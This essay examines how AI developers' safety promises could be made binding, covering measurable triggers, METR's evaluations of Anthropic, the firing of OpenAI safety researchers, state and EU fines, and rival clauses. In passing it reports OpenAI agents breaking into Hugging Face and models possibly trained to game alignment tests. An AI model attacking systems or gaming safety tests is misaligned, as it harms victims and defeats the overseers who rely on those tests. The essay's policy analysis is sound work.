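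Britain is trying a different approach. On 30 November, the day of Altman and Brockman's proposal, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) explains the plan. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

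The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so Trump and China would have to accept the same text, and either country could later ignore it. An agreement to disclose incidents and allow independent checks would still help, because a government would need both before it could trust a rival's promise to slow down. The Compact's four subjects do not include a limit on speed.

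## What would make a promise hold?

A developer that promises only to "pause if risks are too high" can keep its promise forever by never deciding that the risks are too high. It has not said which risks it means, who will measure them, how soon it would have to stop, what it would do if a rival carried on, or what it would lose by breaking its word.

Companies, evaluators and lawmakers have each supplied some of the missing parts, but no developer's promise yet has all of them.

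### A trigger that outsiders can recognise

The trigger is the condition that makes a promise apply. People who disagree about AI should be able to look at the same evidence and agree on whether that condition has been met. xAI's limit on lying was good in this respect, since anyone could compare the published score with the number in the framework.

Incidents are much easier to recognise than dangerous capabilities. Nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. But a promise that applies only after an incident does not protect the first victim, so developers mostly promise to act when a model becomes capable of something dangerous.

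Anthropic ran into this problem with AI that speeds up AI research. Under its policy, one sign that a model is "highly capable" is that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

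More measurement did not settle the matter. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their results. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

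A promise therefore has to specify whether the developer must act when the evidence is inconclusive. If Anthropic had promised to act when the best estimate passed 2, METR's figure of 1.9 would not have required it to act. If it had promised to act unless it could show that the figure was below 2, the same data would have required action, because the interval extends to 2.8. Anthropic followed the stricter rule in 2025, when it added safeguards against biological weapons without being sure that its model needed them.

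The wording also has to specify which causes of acceleration count. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If progress has gone from a speed of 1 to a speed of 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised it to 1.8. A threshold of 2 has therefore been reached only if it counts every cause of the increase.

Some dangers cannot yet be tied to a numerical trigger. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are discussing how to verify safety claims before companies have made any claims precise enough to verify. For now, a promise about losing control of AI may have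 to rely on cruder triggers, such as a model's ability to break out of a test environment.

A trigger can also be precise but secret. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House has a framework for evaluating frontier models and has decided not to release it. Officials can still apply a secret threshold, and secrecy makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass. But outsiders can't tell whether officials applied it to a company they liked.

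### Evidence that outsiders can check

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they should not, for example, own shares in the company they evaluate. The team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

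METR's terms had been much weaker only weeks earlier:

| Published in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September, on the model Claude Mythos 5.1 | Answers and test scores from Anthropic, an interview, and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
| October, on misalignment | The internal Risk Report and nothing else | Veto or redact it, though it did neither |
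| November, on automated research | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews | Redact non-public information, which it did extensively |

In the September summary, METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. Readers had to trust that METR would have refused to approve anything misleading.

The October review examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would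 have detected a higher risk.

A model that is safe because it is weak offers fragile reassurance, since the next one may not be safe and Anthropic intends to make it stronger. If a promise requires only a conclusion of "low risk", a developer could meet it with a weak model as well as with excellent safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. These made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who had read only the published version would have been too optimistic, with no way of knowing it.

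Employee-like access did not solve this problem. METR could state its main conclusions freely in November, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, because data showing how fast a company is improving may also show how it is doing so. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least lets readers see how much they are taking on trust.

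A review must also come before a release if it is to stop a dangerous one. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because, in the months since the release, further tests had shown the model's limits and nobody had reported it automating a key field. The release worked out well, but the evidence that justified it came afterwards.

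Critics also question whether METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

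METR's conduct is some evidence against the first complaint, since it takes no payment from Anthropic for these assessments and has repeatedly said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. METR is useful to a company that wants to keep its promise, but a company that has decided to break it can withdraw the evaluators' access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). If METR left, another evaluator could repeat a standard test but could not reconstruct eleven weeks of conversations.

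### Staff who talk to the evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Three safety researchers at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs in the autumn of 2026 in a dispute partly about such conversations with evaluators.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and OpenAI answered the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

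The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter stated that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

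OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts may be true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing what the company had publicly promised. Either way, the researchers feared that their former colleagues would now be less willing to speak openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. Monitors will learn much less from staff who think they could be fired for a frank answer.

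A better promise would state in advance what employees may tell the evaluator and protect them when they do. California's frontier AI law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to a responsible person inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

Some of these weaknesses come from using a private organisation that works at the company's invitation. In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor unsafe AI projects. A permanent body of this kind could set the same tests for every developer, charge them all a fee, and send inspectors whom no single company could dismiss. But the developers might supply most of its experts, and it might settle on standards they already met. It would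 also need a government's backing to inspect a company that refused to join.

### A penalty larger than the gain

For most promises, the only penalty has been bad publicity. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now add fines:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
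| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same, after amendments | Assess and reduce severe risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
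| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. They must follow their own frameworks and publish a report with each new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

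The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show in another way that it complies.

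A fine deters a company only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $14 billion, as Anthropic reported in February 2026. Waiting for a safeguard would cost it $50 million, and if it doesn't wait, it has a 50% chance of paying the largest possible fine. In California, that fine is $1 million for a single violation, which is less than 40 minutes' revenue. The average cost would be $500,000, so the developer would gain by breaking the rule. The largest European fine would be $420 million and the average cost $210 million, so the developer would do better to wait.

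That comparison understates the pressure on companies in California a little. A lawsuit there could also expose internal documents, alarm customers and lead a court to confirm suspicions of bad faith. Regulators anywhere, including Europe, rarely impose the maximum fine. But California's fine would not change the decision of a company that had already accepted the bad publicity.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

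In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken both its promise and the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required at that level.

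OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High capability in cybersecurity with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI's staff may have intended the narrower meaning, but the company wrote the sentence and explained that meaning when it already had a model to release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to be clear. SB 53 has no such rule, and only the attorney general can bring a case, so neither The Midas Project nor a worried customer could ask a judge to interpret the sentence.

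Fines also apply only to promises that a company puts in the document the law covers. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has complained that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions for models used only internally. Dario Amodei replied that the separate framework was necessary for flexibility, according to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Flexibility is a fair reason to keep research plans out of a legal document but a poor reason to leave out internal use, because AI that automates research can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

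A federal law could replace these state laws with something stronger or weaker. One candidate is the Frontier Act, and Anthropic drafted a variation on it that leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no federal law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and his November plan would let states go further than the federal law. Until Congress acts, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the main American laws that give a safety framework any legal weight.

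### What to do when a rival defects

If a promise has no clause about what rivals do, a company that keeps it must accept falling behind for as long as its competitors choose. Most developers' existing clauses about rivals give the developers too much leeway. OpenAI may lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless rival's, and Anthropic can delay its strongest safeguards until it has good evidence that its rivals are careful.

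A better clause would limit how far and for how long a company may relax its commitment. The time limit matters because companies will sometimes accuse each other wrongly. Suppose two developers each promise to be careful until the other cheats, and in any three-month period each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated. The chance that neither makes this mistake in two years is 0.9 to the power of 16, or about 19%. If one mistake ends the agreement for good, the agreement will probably collapse within two years even if nobody cheats. If the right to relax expires after three months, the same mistakes would disrupt the agreement only about a fifth of the time.

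The clause also needs somebody to decide whether a rival has defected. A company shouldn't judge this alone, because it would gain by finding that the rival had. An evaluator with access to both companies could decide without passing either one's secrets to the other. METR is a natural candidate because it has worked inside Anthropic and investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. Using an evaluator would also keep competitors from discussing their release plans with each other. Antitrust law could still be an obstacle if they agreed on the limits themselves.

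### A cost to rewriting the promise

California's SB 53 largely allows a company to weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. A large developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects but sets no minimum level of safety. A company could raise its danger threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish its reasons several weeks later. OpenAI could have avoided the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex by amending one sentence of its framework before the release.

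New York's amended law takes the same approach. Weakening a commitment is harder in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce severe risks whatever their frameworks contain. Signatories to the Code must also send changes to their frameworks to the AI Office, which can ask why they now accept a risk they once considered unacceptable.

Developers change their thresholds often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both updated since the previous report. These changes may well be improvements, but when a company changes a threshold and then reports that its models don't cross it, readers need to know how the models compared with the old one. A developer could promise to report against both the old and new thresholds for a year.

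A developer could also promise to wait before any weaker rule takes effect. The imaginary company described earlier had a model that scored 85 on a test when its limit was 80, and its filter needed another four months of work. If the company can change its rules at once, it can raise the limit to 90 and release the model that week. If weaker rules take effect only after six months, the filter will be ready first, and the company gains nothing by changing the limit. Stricter rules could still take effect immediately.

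Someone inside the company might also be able to refuse the change. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of such a company have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. This protects directors who choose to give up some profit, but it rarely forces them to. Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and they normally need to own at least 2% of the company between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024, which became widely known only in 2025.

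Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. They can replace directors who treat the company's promises lightly, but this is a slow way to stop an imminent release. The trustees have no general veto over models, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without their consent. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, as of the August Risk Report, the trustees had not used their power to demand an outside review. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has the more direct power to stop a release, but the nonprofit's board and the company's have overlapped heavily.

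### Rewriting a vague promise

With these parts, "we will pause if risks are too high" might become:

| Part | What the developer promises |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The promise applies to any model that scores 80 or more out of 100 on a secret test of help with biological weapons. A score of 70 to 79 counts as 80 unless the evaluator can rule out the danger. |
| Checker | An outside evaluator writes and runs the test. It serves a fixed term of three years, and the developer cannot dismiss it. Staff may tell it anything relevant. |
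| Deadline | Within 48 hours of the result, the developer stops training the model and doesn't release it. It may resume when the evaluator confirms that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. |
| Rival clause | If the evaluator confirms that a rival has released a similar model without a filter, the developer may resume at 95%. This lasts 90 days unless the evaluator renews it. |
| Sanction | The developer has already placed $1 billion of its shares with a trustee. If an arbitrator finds a breach, they go to a public health fund. |
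| Changes | Weaker terms take effect after six months and never apply to a model already in training. |

The sanction is the least familiar part, but developers can afford it. A company valued at $1 trillion could provide the shares by setting aside 0.1% of its stock. Amodei listed contributing 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund as one of the costly things his company had done for safety.

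Suppose a new model scores 74. The evaluator can't rule out the danger, so training stops two days later. The filter needs four months, and the delay will cost the company $600 million. If the company breaks the promise instead and has an 80% chance of losing the arbitration, its expected loss is $800 million, so it does better to wait. Under the original sentence, its managers could have decided that the risk was not "too high" and released the model, and no one could have shown that they had broken their word.

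### How a determined developer could still evade it

The company decides what it calls a model. It could submit a plain version that scores 65, then sell a version with search tools and more reasoning time, which would have scored 85. Google and its critics had a similar argument about whether an updated Deep Think was a new model. The promise could require a new test after every significant update, but someone would have to define "significant".

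A developer might also hold back certain biology papers from training until after the test, which could defeat a limit on perplexity too. An evaluator with full access to the training process would probably notice, so the developer would want to limit that access. It could do this without dismissing anyone, by answering questions slowly, classifying the relevant files as commercially sensitive, or letting employees see that colleagues who talk to the evaluator don't get promoted. Or it could train the model in a subsidiary or with a partner abroad that never signed the commitment.

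The six-month delay has a loophole too. A company could publish a much weaker policy every year, describe it as a precaution, and let it take effect before the next generation of models enters training. To close this loophole, the promise would have to require an independent body to approve any weaker policy, though the company would then have a reason to influence who sits on that body.

Most of these tricks require the cooperation of engineers, lawyers and managers, any of whom might object or tell the evaluator. That makes the detailed promise much harder to evade than the vague one. But a developer can also break it openly and forfeit its bond. If releasing the model four months early is worth $600 million, a $1 billion bond is probably enough to deter the developer. If the company's leaders believe that those four months will decide who controls the most powerful technology in history,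 they may consider even $100 billion a reasonable price. Only someone with the power to stop the training could then hold them to the promise, and no private evaluator currently has that power.
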